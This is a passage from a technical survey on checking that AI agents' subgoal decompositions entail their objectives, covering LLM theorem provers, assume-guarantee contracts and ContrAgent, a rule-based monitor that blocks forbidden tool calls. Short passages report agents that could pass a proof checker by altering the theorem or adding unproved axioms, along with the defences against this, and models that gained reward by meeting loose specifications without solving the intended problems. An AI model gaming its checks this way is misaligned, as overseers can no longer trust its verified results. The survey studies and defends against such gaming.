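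A merge verifier examines actual results, so it can detect a damaged file that no formula covers, but it runs after the subtasks. In the migration, a merge verifier that compared the two databases at minute 180 would find the 24,000 missing records, whereas an entailment check would find the gap before the export. A merge verifier that only confirmed that the new database contained 1,000,000 records would violate the theorem's assumption by accepting the faulty migration. The theorem does not establish that any particular merge verifier is good enough. In tests, Eureka completed all 170 of its recursive tasks, and Wong and colleagues observed no false final result.

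Wong and colleagues also point out that the induction fails if goals support each other in a circle. If the agent counts goal A as established because of B and B because of A, the induction has no leaf goal to start from. They solve this by treating the whole circle as one goal, which needs a sound check of its own.

Goal Decomposition Trees are closer to the entailment requirement, because the proofs concern the design and come before the agent acts. The conditions that the designer must prove are entailments. Each node's conditions involve only that node and its immediate subgoals, so the designer can replace one part of the tree without proving everything again. This would be useful for a language-model agent that revises its plan during a task. The main difference is that a human designer writes a Goal Decomposition Tree in logic from the start, whereas a language-model agent has to produce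 both the subgoals and the formulas itself.

### Subgoals the agent cannot achieve

The induction assumes that the leaf goals are true, but an entailment check doesn't show that the agent can make them true. Subgoal S4 completes the argument for the migration even if the agent has no permission to freeze the old database.

Van Lamsweerde calls a goal realizable by an agent if the agent can achieve the goal alone, given what it can monitor and control. A goal may be unrealizable because the agent can't observe something the goal depends on, can't control what has to change, or would need to know the future.

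The nuclear plant provides a worked case. After the conflict is resolved, the goal is that the injection signal is on exactly when the pressure is low and the plant is not in normal start-up or cool-down. The control software can measure the pressure but can't detect these phases. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore introduce an override and split the goal in two:

- The signal is on exactly when the pressure is low and the override is off.
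- The override is on exactly when the plant is in normal start-up or cool-down.

Replacing "the override is off" with "the plant is not in normal start-up or cool-down" shows that these subgoals entail the goal. But the software can't achieve the override subgoal, for the same reason it couldn't achieve the original goal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore split it again. A human operator must press a block button when the plant enters either phase and a reset button when it leaves, and the software must turn the override on and off in response. The operator's part becomes an expectation. An agent without permission to freeze the database could likewise make S4 an expectation on the database administrator, but it would then have to confirm that the administrator had frozen the database.

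Goal Decomposition Trees include part of this check. Each leaf goal has an action, and the designer must prove that the action is possible at that point and that its result entails the leaf goal. The designer also states what remains true if the action fails. For example, a robot that tries to move one cell right either moves or stays where it is. These proofs depend on accurate descriptions of the actions, which are easier to write for a robot on a grid than for an agent using a website.

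### Trivial decompositions

An agent can also pass the check by giving the objective as its only subgoal. Any statement entails itself, so if S1 is identical to G, no counterexample exists. This decomposition meets all three of van Lamsweerde's conditions if G is possible and does not follow from the domain properties alone. It is complete and consistent, and removing its one subgoal breaks the entailment.

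The repetition may be harder to spot. For the migration, an agent could propose "transfer the records without loss", which is the objective in different words. It could also keep its original subgoals and add a domain property that if S1, S2 and S3 are true, then so is G. The solver would accept this, although the agent has only asserted what it was supposed to show. The added domain property is also false here.

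One way to exclude trivial decompositions is to require every subgoal to be easier than the goal it comes from. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), a method for training language models on mathematics, assigns each problem a difficulty level and requires every subproblem to have a lower level than its parent. In one example, the chain rule of calculus breaks a level-4 problem into problems of levels 3, 2 and 1. The paper reports that decomposition without such checks failed in 21.6% of cases, a figure that also includes irrelevant and misleading subproblems.

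The same requirement guarantees that decomposition ends. Wong and colleagues prove that if every goal has a whole-number rank of zero or more, and every subgoal has a lower rank than its parent, the agent can't split goals forever. Without such a rank, an agent told to continue until every goal is simple enough may never stop, so the system needs a budget or another stopping rule. Mermet and colleagues use a similar device for repeated actions. To prove that a robot will reach its destination, the designer chooses a quantity that decreases with every repetition, such as the distance left to travel.

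A suitable measure of difficulty is easy to find for calculus problems and robots on a grid, but most of an agent's work has no obvious one. It is unclear, for example, how many levels separate "move the database" from "export the records". A more practical rule may be to accept a leaf goal only if the agent can name an action that achieves it and a test that would confirm it. An agent could still restate the objective higher up the tree, but before starting work it would have to replace the restatement with something it can do.

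## Entailment checks in AI theorem proving

AI agents that prove theorems already follow the entailment requirement. The agent proposes subgoals, which are smaller theorems called lemmas. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, must confirm that the lemmas together imply the original theorem before the agent tries to prove them.

Six systems from 2025 and 2026 work this way. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) and *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) present systems that prove mathematical theorems in the proof assistant Lean. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025) presents LMGPA, a prover for TLA+, a language engineers use to specify distributed systems. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves in Lean that programs meet their specifications. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and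 colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses another proof assistant, Rocq, to prove lemmas about whether real-time systems meet their deadlines. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system, which handles research results in theoretical computer science.

### Proof sketches

The agent begins with a proof sketch, which derives the theorem from the subgoals but has a placeholder where the proof of each subgoal should be. The placeholder is `sorry` in Lean and `admit` in Rocq. This Lean sketch simplifies an example by Liu and colleagues:

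```
theorem sums (a b c d : Nat) : a + c ≤ b + d := by
  have h1 : a ≤ b := by sorry
  have h2 : c ≤ d := by sorry
  exact Nat.add_le_add h1 h2
```

The first line states the theorem, and each line starting with `have` states a subgoal. The last line derives the theorem from the two subgoals, using a fact from Lean's library about adding inequalities. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of any proof, so its acceptance of the sketch shows that the subgoals imply the theorem. If the agent had left out c ≤ d, the last line would have had no h2 to use, and Lean would have rejected the sketch.

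The theorem in this example is false, because a could be 1 and the other three numbers 0. Lean accepts the sketch anyway, since it checks only that the theorem would follow from the subgoals. The mistake becomes apparent later, when the agent fails to prove a ≤ b.

Once the proof assistant has accepted the sketch, the agent works on the subgoals. In Hilbert, described by Varambally and colleagues, a language model trained to write Lean proofs tries each subgoal first. If it fails, a general-purpose model tries to write a short proof. If that fails too, the general-purpose model writes a sketch for the subgoal, and the procedure repeats one level down, to a depth of at most five. When every subgoal has a proof, the system combines the proofs with the sketch. By the induction argument for trees of goals, the theorem is then true. Systems of this kind still check the finished proof as a whole,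 which takes little compute and catches mistakes made in combining the parts.

Subgoals can also change when a system turns them into separate tasks. In Hilbert, a language model copies each subgoal out of the sketch as a separate theorem and might drop an assumption. Lean therefore checks again that the copied theorems imply the original one. Davis avoids the copying step with a program that reads the subgoals directly from the structure of the Lean code.

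LMGPA needs no placeholders, because a TLA+ proof already consists of claims proved from smaller claims. Suppose the theorem is that F implies G, and the language model proposes the subgoals A and B. LMGPA then runs automatic provers to check that A, B and F together imply G. The provers have up to 45 seconds by default, and LMGPA treats a timeout as a failure. In one case that Zhou and Tripakis report, a subgoal was the contrapositive of the theorem ("if not G, then not F"). The decomposition was valid because the two statements are equivalent, but the provers timed out and LMGPA rejected it.

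### Repairing a decomposition

A decomposition can fail because the subgoals do not imply the goal, or because the agent cannot prove one of the subgoals. The table compares how the systems respond to each failure and how they discourage subgoals that are no easier than the goal.

| System | Subgoals do not imply the goal | Agent cannot prove a subgoal | Guard against lack of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
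| Hilbert | Corrects the sketch using Lean's error messages | Splits the subgoal again, or rewrites the sketch if a model judges the subgoal false | Instructions in the prompt, depth limit |
| Gödel's Poetry | Makes up to six corrections, then decomposes an earlier goal differently | Splits it again, up to 20 levels deep | Instructions in the prompt, depth limit |
| LMGPA | Tries up to four times, using the provers' output | Splits it again, and gives up on the theorem if that fails | None |
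| Goedel-Code-Prover | Discards the decomposition and tries again | Revises the proof but not the decomposition | Score based on the size of the subgoals |
| ProsaBuddy | Revises the sketch | Splits it again and keeps the subgoals already proved | Detector for repeated failures |
| Turing Agent | Does not accept the decomposition | Revises the proof or splits the subgoal again | No specific test |

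In ProsaBuddy, a primary agent writes the sketch and gives each leaf goal to a subagent. If a subagent fails, it reports what went wrong and what information it lacked. The primary agent uses this report to split only the failed subgoal, which preserves the other subagents' work.

The systems also differ in when they check for false subgoals. Hilbert asks a language model whether a subgoal is true only after several attempts to prove it have failed, because a successful proof would settle the question with less computation. Goedel-Code-Prover looks for counterexamples before it tries to prove anything. It uses a tool called quickcheck to try random values in each subgoal, and it rejects the whole decomposition if any value makes a subgoal false. In the sketch above, this would quickly find values that make a ≤ b false. The tool can miss a rare counterexample, so a subgoal that passes may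 still be false.

### Subgoals that are no easier than the theorem

A decomposition can pass an entailment check by restating the objective as a subgoal, as the trivial decompositions of the database migration showed. The same problem occurs in theorem proving. Davis illustrates Gödel's Poetry with a sketch, written by GPT-5, of a proof that there are infinitely many primes. The first two of its five subgoals are identical, and the fifth is the theorem itself, which the last line of the sketch cites.

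Lean accepts this sketch, but the check establishes almost nothing. The agent was supposed to show that the first four subgoals imply the theorem, but it has left that step unproved in the fifth placeholder. If the system supplies the first four subgoals as assumptions when it proves the fifth, the remaining problem is easier than the original. Otherwise, the agent still has to solve the original problem. The prompt asks for subgoals simpler than the theorem, but nothing enforces this.

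Goedel-Code-Prover measures simplicity instead. Li and colleagues require the derivation to use every proposed subgoal, and they count the logical and program operators in each statement. If d(G) is the count for the goal, the reduction in difficulty is

r = max(1 − d̄/d(G), 0)

where d̄ is a smoothed maximum of the subgoals' counts, never smaller than the largest of them. One of their examples is a function that finds the only number in a list that appears once. The goal has 18 operators and its two subgoals have 7 and 8, so r is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. A restatement with as many operators as the goal gets r = 0. The system uses r as the score of a decomposition if the subgoals imply the goal and no subgoal has a known counterexample. Otherwise the score is zero.

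The system uses the score both to train the model and to rank decompositions while working on a problem. Counting operators is crude, since short statements can be extremely hard to prove, but it worked well on the Verina benchmark. The measure behind the score correctly ranked about 90% of pairs containing one problem the system proved and one it did not.

ProsaBuddy monitors progress with a tool that compares Rocq's output after each attempt with the earlier output. If repeated attempts on an unchanged part of the proof produce nothing new, the tool warns the agent and may temporarily block further attempts. This prevents the agent from repeating itself, but not from proposing a restated theorem.

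### Results

In 2025, Varambally and colleagues reported that Hilbert solved 99.2% of the test problems in miniF2F, which come from school mathematics competitions, and 462 of 660 problems (70.0%) in PutnamBench, which come from a competition for university students. Other systems have since scored higher. Tan (2026) puts Seed-Prover 1.5 at nearly 88% on PutnamBench in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. The most advanced work has also moved from competition problems to research. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 research manuscripts written by a model. According to Chen and colleagues, 99 of the collection's 121 problems in theoretical computer science already had complete Lean proofs.

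Gödel's Poetry reached 90.4% on miniF2F without decomposition. Davis writes that decomposition improves this significantly but gives no figure. LMGPA's results, also from 2025, are more informative. Zhou and Tripakis tested it on 26 theorems about distributed protocols and 93 mathematical theorems. With its best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it proved 50.0% of the protocol theorems and 59.1% of the mathematical ones. The same model proved 0% and 29.0% when it wrote whole proofs. Much of this difference comes from the automatic provers, though, which proved 38.5% and 49.5% with a few fixed rules and no language model.

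Among the 2026 systems, Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 program-verification tasks, while the next-best system proved 23.8%. Li and colleagues caution that the systems did not have equal amounts of computation. ProsaBuddy proved 17 of 24 scheduling lemmas. The five systems that Liu and colleagues compared it with each proved at most three, although all used GPT-5.4 and had access to the same library.

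These comparisons show that decomposition helps, but they do not isolate the entailment check. The ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, have the same limitation:

- Hilbert solved 75% of miniF2F with no decomposition and 98.7% with up to three levels.
- On Verina, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the tasks by itself and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro decomposed them first.
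- ProsaBuddy proved 14 lemmas without decomposition, compared with 17 for the full system. Liu and colleagues ran each version only once per lemma, so a difference of three could be partly luck.

None of the six measured the value of the check. Doing so would require running the same system with and without it, and letting the version without it work on decompositions that the proof assistant would have rejected.

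Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of Goedel-Code-Prover's attempted decompositions, depending on the benchmark. This is some indirect evidence that the check helps, since without it the system might have spent its effort on lemmas that could not be combined into a proof. But the rates overstate how often the subgoals were inadequate, because the language model also has to write the derivation of the goal from the subgoals. Lean rejects the decomposition if that derivation contains an error, even when the subgoals are sufficient.

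Hilbert's failures on PutnamBench suggest that writing an acceptable sketch is a distinct skill. With the weaker model gpt-oss-120b, the system never produced a usable sketch for 87% of the problems it failed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share was 27%, and the most common failure was that the system had sufficient subgoals but could not prove them.

### Turing Agent

Turing Agent states the entailment requirement most explicitly. An agent can split a goal only after Lean verifies its proof that the child statements, taken as assumptions, imply the complete parent statement. The system can then give independent child statements to different agents, which may split them further under the same rule. It also checks completed proofs before using them to prove the parent.

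The system starts from a mathematical text in ordinary language, so it also has to write the theorem in Lean. Chen and colleagues give this job to a separate agent, which searches Lean's libraries for existing definitions, writes new ones where necessary, and produces a formal statement. After Lean checks the syntax and types, the agent compares the statement with the original text, looking for changes to the assumptions, the conclusion, the kinds of objects involved and the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there exists". The main theorem must pass this review before any proof begins, and nobody can change it afterwards.

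The agent requests the same review for intermediate statements only when a concept is new or its formal meaning is uncertain, when the assumptions are unclear, or when a reworded statement might change the argument. Reviewing every statement would take too many model calls.

A badly translated intermediate statement cannot make the final theorem wrong, because Lean checks both the proof of that statement and its role in the proof of the parent. If the statement means something other than what the agent intended, the agent may waste time on it, but whatever it proves is still a valid step towards the fixed theorem. An agent that acts in the world lacks this protection. If it mistranslates the subgoal "freeze writes to the old database", it may freeze writes to the wrong one.

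When the proof is complete, Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies proofs, checks the whole proof again. Another agent then compares the proof with the original argument and flags missing steps, unsupported assumptions or a different line of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues tested translation separately from proof, using 143 theorems from recent papers. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Lean accepted 99.3% of Turing Agent's formal statements, but another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged that only 61.5% also kept the original meaning. With GLM-5.3, the figures were 97.2% and 57.3%. In the DeepSeek run, 54 of the 142 accepted statements failed the review. Lean would accept a valid proof of any of these, but the proof might establish the wrong theorem. Claude Code, the strongest alternative, did worse, at 29.4% and 40.6% with the same two models.

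In the proof test, the agents received 248 theorems that people had already stated in Lean, with an informal proof of each and the helper lemmas from the original project. Turing Agent proved about 83% of them with either model. The translation test used different theorems, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that stating a theorem correctly is at least as hard as proving it.

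The proof test is also a reason not to give the entailment rule too much credit. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code proved 86.7% of the theorems and Turing Agent proved 82.7%, even though Claude Code is a general coding agent with no built-in rule about decompositions. With GLM-5.3, Turing Agent was ahead by 2.4 percentage points. Both agents had to produce a complete proof that Lean accepted, and for theorems of this size that final check may be enough on its own.

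An early check probably matters more in long proofs. Turing Agent completed three of the unfinished proofs in OpenAI's collection. The hardest concerns a random logical formula that grows one clause at a time until no assignment of true and false can satisfy it. The proof shows that the variance of the number of clauses needed is at most a constant multiple of the number of variables. It contains 108 verified auxiliary statements, so an insufficient decomposition near the top could have wasted a lot of work.

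Turing Agent also proved statements that it never used in the final proof. Such a decomposition violates van Lamsweerde's minimality condition, but in theorem proving the unused lemmas only waste computation. An office agent that pursues an unnecessary subgoal could send an email or delete a file needlessly.

In another of the three proofs, the objective differs from what a reader might expect. The problem's title refers to number systems of positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Turing Agent proved a companion result for characteristic zero, where this never happens. Chen and colleagues explain the difference, but Lean's check alone would not reveal it.

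### Why theorem proving suits the check

In most of these tests, the objective was already a formula, which removes the step where Turing Agent lost about two-fifths of its theorems. Office tasks are rarely stated as formulas. A manager who asks for a summary of "the important contracts" has not defined "important", and the agent cannot derive a conclusion that nobody has stated precisely.

Even a formal objective can be too weak. Tan trained models to write programs along with proofs that the programs met their specifications. The average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from models learning to satisfy loose specifications without solving the intended problems.

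Mathematicians have also written down and proved many facts that an agent can use as domain properties, including the hundreds of thousands of theorems in Lean's library, Mathlib. Access to such a library helped both ProsaBuddy and Hilbert. ProsaBuddy proved 12 lemmas instead of 17 when Liu and colleagues removed its access to everything except the files needed to state each lemma. Without its search engine for Mathlib, Hilbert solved slightly fewer miniF2F problems, and with one of its two provers it used 4.0 million tokens of general reasoning per decomposed problem instead of 2.3 million. Web tasks have no comparable library. Nobody has proved, for example, that a shop's search page lists every product, and a redesign could make that false.

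Checking a proof is reliable and takes little compute, so agents can make many failed attempts. In a version of the PutnamBench test that allowed one run per problem, Hilbert called Lean about 3,000 times on average for each problem it solved. An agent that operates software cannot try 3,000 server configurations on paying customers. It could check the logic of a decomposition just as often, but it would still have to carry out the leaf goals in the real system.

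The checker must also be hard to bypass. Liu and colleagues warn that an agent might change the theorem, weaken a definition or add an unproved axiom. ProsaBuddy therefore compares the finished file with a saved copy of the original and rejects any change outside the proof, apart from imports of trusted libraries. Goedel-Code-Prover rejects proofs that rely on any axioms beyond three standard ones.

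Finally, a theorem stays true once it is proved, so agents can prove subgoals in any order or at the same time without undoing each other's work. Theorem provers also largely avoid false leaf reports and false domain properties, because the proof assistant checks every leaf goal and the facts in the library have been proved. Both errors remain possible in office work, web tasks and software operations, where a true statement can also become false. For example, a colleague can edit a finished spreadsheet, a hotel can sell its last room while the agent is still comparing flights, and an automatic update can restart a server that the agent has just shut down.

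Verifying a single program falls between these cases. The program and its specification are fixed formal texts, so Goedel-Code-Prover can use the same method as a mathematical prover. Its counterexample search showed that 47 of the 427 verification goals were false, meaning the program did not meet its specification. But a deployed program also depends on permissions, networks and users, which the proof does not cover.

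## Subgoals assigned to components that affect each other

An agent often assigns the subgoals of an objective to other agents or programs. In theorem proving this is safe, because proving one lemma cannot invalidate the proof of another. In a working system, a component can meet its own specification and still break something that another component relies on.

Suppose an agent has to get 3,000 orders charged within an hour. A payment service charges every order within a minute of receiving it, as long as it receives no more than 100 orders in any minute. The agent asks a second agent to submit all 3,000 orders by minute 59. The second agent submits them all in the first minute, and the overloaded payment service loses most of them. Both components met their specifications, because the second agent submitted the orders in time and the payment service's guarantee covers only up to 100 orders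 a minute.

A solver could find this counterexample before the work starts if the premises stated the payment service's limit. Engineers who build systems from separate components also have a theory for calculating what to require of a component that does not exist yet.

### Contracts and the missing component

A contract for a component is a pair of conditions (a, g). The component must make the guarantee g true only when the assumption a is true of its surroundings, so its full obligation is p = a → g. For the payment service, a is that at most 100 orders arrive in any minute, and g is that the service charges every order within a minute of its arrival.

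Take two contracts, C1 = (a1, g1) and C2 = (a2, g2), with obligations p1 and p2, and a contract C = (a, g) for the whole system. The theory defines three operations:

- Refinement: C1 refines C2 if a2 entails a1 and p1 entails p2. A component that satisfies C1 then works wherever C2 requires it to and guarantees at least as much. (Requirements engineers use the same word for decomposition.)
- Composition: C1 and C2 together have the guarantee p1 ∧ p2 and the assumption (p1 ∧ p2) → (a1 ∧ a2). The surroundings have to supply only those assumptions that the two components do not secure for each other.
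- Quotient: C/C2 has the assumption a ∧ p2 and the guarantee g ∧ a2.

When C2 describes the component already in place, the quotient C/C2 is the requirement for the missing component. The missing component may assume that the system's surroundings are as specified and that the existing component meets its obligation. It must guarantee the objective and keep the existing component's assumption true. This is the weakest requirement that suffices, because X composed with C2 refines the whole system's contract C exactly when X refines C/C2. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, trace the problem of specifying a missing component to 1983 work on communication protocols. The quotient formula for contracts dates from 2018.

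In the payment example, the objective g is that every order is charged by minute 60. The quotient requires the submitting agent to secure g and keep a2 true, which means that no more than 100 orders arrive in any minute. The agent cannot charge orders itself, so an engineer would replace g with something it controls, submitting every order by minute 59. It is easy to check by hand that this and a2 together secure g. Under the limit in a2, the payment service charges each order within a minute of its arrival, so it has charged them all by minute 60. The agent could submit up to 5,900 orders by minute 59, more than the 3,000 it needs to submit. The original instruction lacked only the limit of 100 orders a minute.

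*Pacti* (2023) presents a program that calculates quotients for contracts made of linear inequalities. In one example, a system receives a number i of at most 1 and must output a number of at most 2i + 1. An existing component accepts any i up to 2 and outputs a number o of at most 2i. The missing component receives o but not i. It can assume o is at most 2, and it must output at most o + 1. Since o is at most 2i, the final output is at most 2i + 1.

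The missing component may assume the obligation p2 but not the bare guarantee g2. If it could assume g2, the submitting agent could flood the payment service and then be excused because the service had stopped charging orders. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, study this problem for components that make assumptions about each other. Two such components can both satisfy their contracts while each breaks its guarantee, because each has violated the other's assumption. For the contracts they consider, they prove that the local contracts ensure the overall specification exactly when each component's guarantee entails what its neighbours assume about it and there is no circle of components in which each could violate an assumption of the next. Circles of goals cause the same problem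 in the induction argument for trees.

### A warehouse robot's controller

Damera and colleagues tested the quotient with a language model as the designer. Their system, C-BASE, calculates the requirement for a missing component, gives that requirement to the model, tests what the model produces, and then runs the result in the complete system.

The missing component was the controller of a simulated warehouse robot, which sets its speed and turning rate. The robot has to drive 12 metres to a dock within 90 seconds, at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. Three other components were fixed, and each one relies on the controller not to turn too fast:

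- Perception reports the distance to the worker. The report is at most 0.40 seconds old and overstates the distance by at most 0.30 metres, provided that the robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians per second while a person is in view.
- Localization estimates the robot's position to within 0.05 metres when it stands still, provided that it did not turn faster than 1.0 radian per second in the two seconds before stopping.
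- The drive carries out commands accurately, provided that they never exceed 1.0 radian per second.

The quotient includes these turning limits. It also refers to the true distance to the worker, which is not available to the controller, so Damera and colleagues strengthened it into a requirement on the reported distance. They increased the 0.40 metres by 0.34 metres for errors, plus the distance the robot and the worker could cover between the observation and the next command. At full speed and with the oldest permitted report, the robot needs a reported distance of about 1.64 metres.

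The model, a version of Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, received the job in three forms:

- The derived requirement was the strengthened quotient, with its formulas explained in words.
- The mission-only requirement covered the speed limit, the dock and a reported distance of 0.40 metres, on the assumption that the other components work perfectly.
- The natural-language task described the system's requirement and every neighbour's error bounds and turning limits, without formulas.

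Each design had to pass 482 simulated scenarios. The simulated neighbours were about as inaccurate as their contracts allowed with the derived requirement and the natural-language task. They were perfectly accurate with the mission-only requirement, as that requirement assumes.

The model first tried to write a whole controller, then a "governor" that corrects the commands of the robot's existing route follower. It had up to six attempts at each and received counterexamples after failures. None of these designs passed under any of the three conditions, so the model instead chose from a menu of 384 ready-made governors.

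The derived requirement admitted 12 of the 384 designs. All 12 were safe at the contract bounds, meaning the robot met the system's requirement even with its neighbours at their permitted limits. The mission-only requirement admitted 112 designs, of which 88 were unsafe and 24 were safe, so the derived requirement must have rejected at least 12 safe designs.

The model chose safe designs under all three conditions. Damera and colleagues then had it choose 20 more times under the mission-only requirement, and three of those choices were among the 88 unsafe designs. Random choices from the 112 designs would have included far more unsafe ones, so the model seems to have favoured cautious designs without being told about the neighbours' limits. The researchers ran the first of the three unsafe choices in the complete simulated system, along with the original selections. The table shows the number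 of runs in which the robot met the system's requirement.

| Model's choice | Safe at the bounds | Ordinary runs | Runs at the edge | Closest to worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived requirement | Yes | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Mission-only, first choice | Yes | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.57 m |
| Mission-only, unsafe choice | No | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Natural-language task | Yes | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.22 m |

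Ordinary runs did not distinguish the safe designs from the unsafe one. Thirty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence. The researchers therefore searched for a difficult setting that the contracts still permitted, with large errors in the reported positions of the robot and the worker. In that setting, the unsafe design came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs. The design chosen under the derived requirement passed all four of its runs, but a design that failed as often as the unsafe one would still pass four random runs about 28% of the time.

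The unsafe design didn't break neighbouring components' assumptions, but failed because it left too little room for errors in what they reported. A different controller did break one of those assumptions by spinning at 1.2 radians per second before holding still and then docking. It passed every mission-only scenario, but the derived requirement rejected it for exceeding localization's turning limit. In all nine runs of the complete system, localization lost accuracy after the spin. The robot stopped 0.26 metres from the dock and reported that it had arrived.

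Damera and colleagues prove that tests with perfect stand-ins cannot reliably catch such errors, however many scenarios they include. Some unsafe controllers behave exactly like a safe one whenever the neighbours are perfect. Tests can distinguish the two only if the stand-ins sometimes perform as badly as their contracts allow. Checking the turning limits directly can also rule out a controller that breaks them.

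### Whether the logic made the difference

The natural-language task contained no formulas but also led to a safe choice. It listed the facts from which the researchers had calculated the derived requirement. Its scenarios also put the neighbours at their limits, so an unsafe governor would have failed the tests even if the model had not used those facts. The mission-only condition had neither the facts nor the harder scenarios. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the logic from the effects of stating the neighbours' assumptions and testing against them.

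For this robot, stating and testing the assumptions may have been enough, since an engineer can list three turning limits by hand. The calculation is more useful when there are many neighbours or their contracts change, because it includes every assumption that someone has recorded. To test this, Damera and colleagues changed one contract at a time and checked 288 of the governors on an earlier set of 98 scenarios. With the original contracts, 24 were safe. When perception could be 0.80 seconds late instead of 0.40, 12 were safe, and when localization's error at rest rose to 0.20 metres, none were. In every variant the quotient admitted exactly the safe governors, while the mission-only requirement always admitted the same 120.

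The strengthened version lost some of this precision. It admitted 12 of the 24 governors that were safe under the original contracts and none of the 12 that were safe with slower perception. With slower perception, an agent that relied on it would have concluded that none of the available designs was acceptable.

A quotient also cannot include a condition that nobody has recorded. When the researchers made perception the missing component, the model wrote working code for it, but the first run in the complete system exposed a dropped laser scan that no test scenario had covered. They added the scenario, the model rewrote the code, and the new version passed all 30 runs. This shows that the method can work for code a model writes itself, but the evidence comes from one model and one simulated task, and the contracts needed calibration before the trials.

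### Contracts on tool calls

C-BASE tests a component before it joins the system. For an agent that acts through tools, a program can also check each call as the agent makes it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which makes these checks without a language model.

In one example, an agent may issue a refund only after an approval, and for at most $42. If it proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call and tells the agent why. A contract can also include an assumption, such as that the policy service supplies valid authorizations, so that someone reading the log can tell whether the agent or its surroundings failed. Some guarantees require a later action, such as sending a confirmation after every refund. The agent can meet these at any time until the session ends, so ContrAgent keeps them pending and reminds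 the agent at the end. Before the contracts are used, ContrAgent also checks whether they can all apply and be satisfied together, much like the consistency check on a decomposition.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks whose rules permit some requests and forbid others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
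|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker model also made the agent less capable, and it completed 68% of the permitted tasks under ContrAgent.

ContrAgent can also find violations in recorded runs that reached the right result. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. It completed no task in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Much of this drop came from a minor rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains in all four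 attempts without a violation.

These contracts help make leaf goals reliable, but they do not show that the leaf goals entail the objective. For example, an agent could avoid issuing a forbidden refund by doing nothing. ContrAgent also can check only what appears in the tool calls, and a person has to review the contracts before use. Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across several agents to future work. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that no study offers a general way to verify arbitrary multi-agent systems from their parts.

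### Contracts with success probabilities

A language model meets a guarantee only some of the time, so some researchers add a minimum probability of success to each contract. Klukas and Neary (2026) also add a time limit in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*. They train teams of agents, which are not language models, to complete tasks such as opening the gates of a maze. Contracts are not tied to particular agents, so if the king-shaped piece keeps failing to reach a pressure plate, the knight can take over. The argument for the whole team still holds if the knight meets the same contract. The teams succeeded in every final evaluation on three benchmarks, but Klukas and Neary estimate the success probabilities from trial runs and note that these estimates are not certified lower bounds.

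The bound for trees of goals, known as the union bound, also shows how reliable the parts have to be here. If ten subgoals each fail at most 1% of the time, all ten succeed with a probability of at least

1 − 10 × 0.01 = 90%.

If the ten subgoals failed independently, they would all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so assuming independence barely improves on the 90% bound. A 99% guarantee would require each subgoal to fail at most 0.1% of the time. If each could fail 10% of the time, the bound would be zero.

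*Raven* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents, extends this bound to handoffs and planning. A chain of ten subtasks has nine handoffs. If each handoff also fails at most 1% of the time, the guarantee falls to 81%. If the coordinating agent produces a valid plan 95% of the time, the guarantee falls to 0.95 × 0.81, or about 77%. An entailment check could improve the planning figure, but even with perfect planning the guarantee would be no better than 81%.

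Failures are often not independent, especially when the agents use the same model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this in an experiment with 18,000 two-agent missions. When at least one of two agents with the same model failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how the agents work together. Suppose each fails 10% of the time:

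| | Independent failures | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 81% | 89.5% |
| Both agents fail | 1% | 9.5% |

The overlap in the two agents' failures helps if the objective needs both to succeed. But if the second agent is a backup or reviewer for the first, it is nearly useless, because it usually fails on the same missions. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

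Showing that a subgoal is reliable also takes many trials. The formula that Damera and colleagues use requires 299 independent trials without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%. Their 30 runs support an upper limit of 9.5%, and ten components with that limit would have a combined guaranteed success rate of only 5%.

For language-model agents, even these figures may be too optimistic. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so formulas for independent trials do not directly apply. *Raven* also warns that an agent's average benchmark score does not establish how often it will fail at a particular point in a plan. When the model changes, engineers can keep the same contracts but have to estimate the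 probabilities again from new runs.

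## Missing and false domain properties

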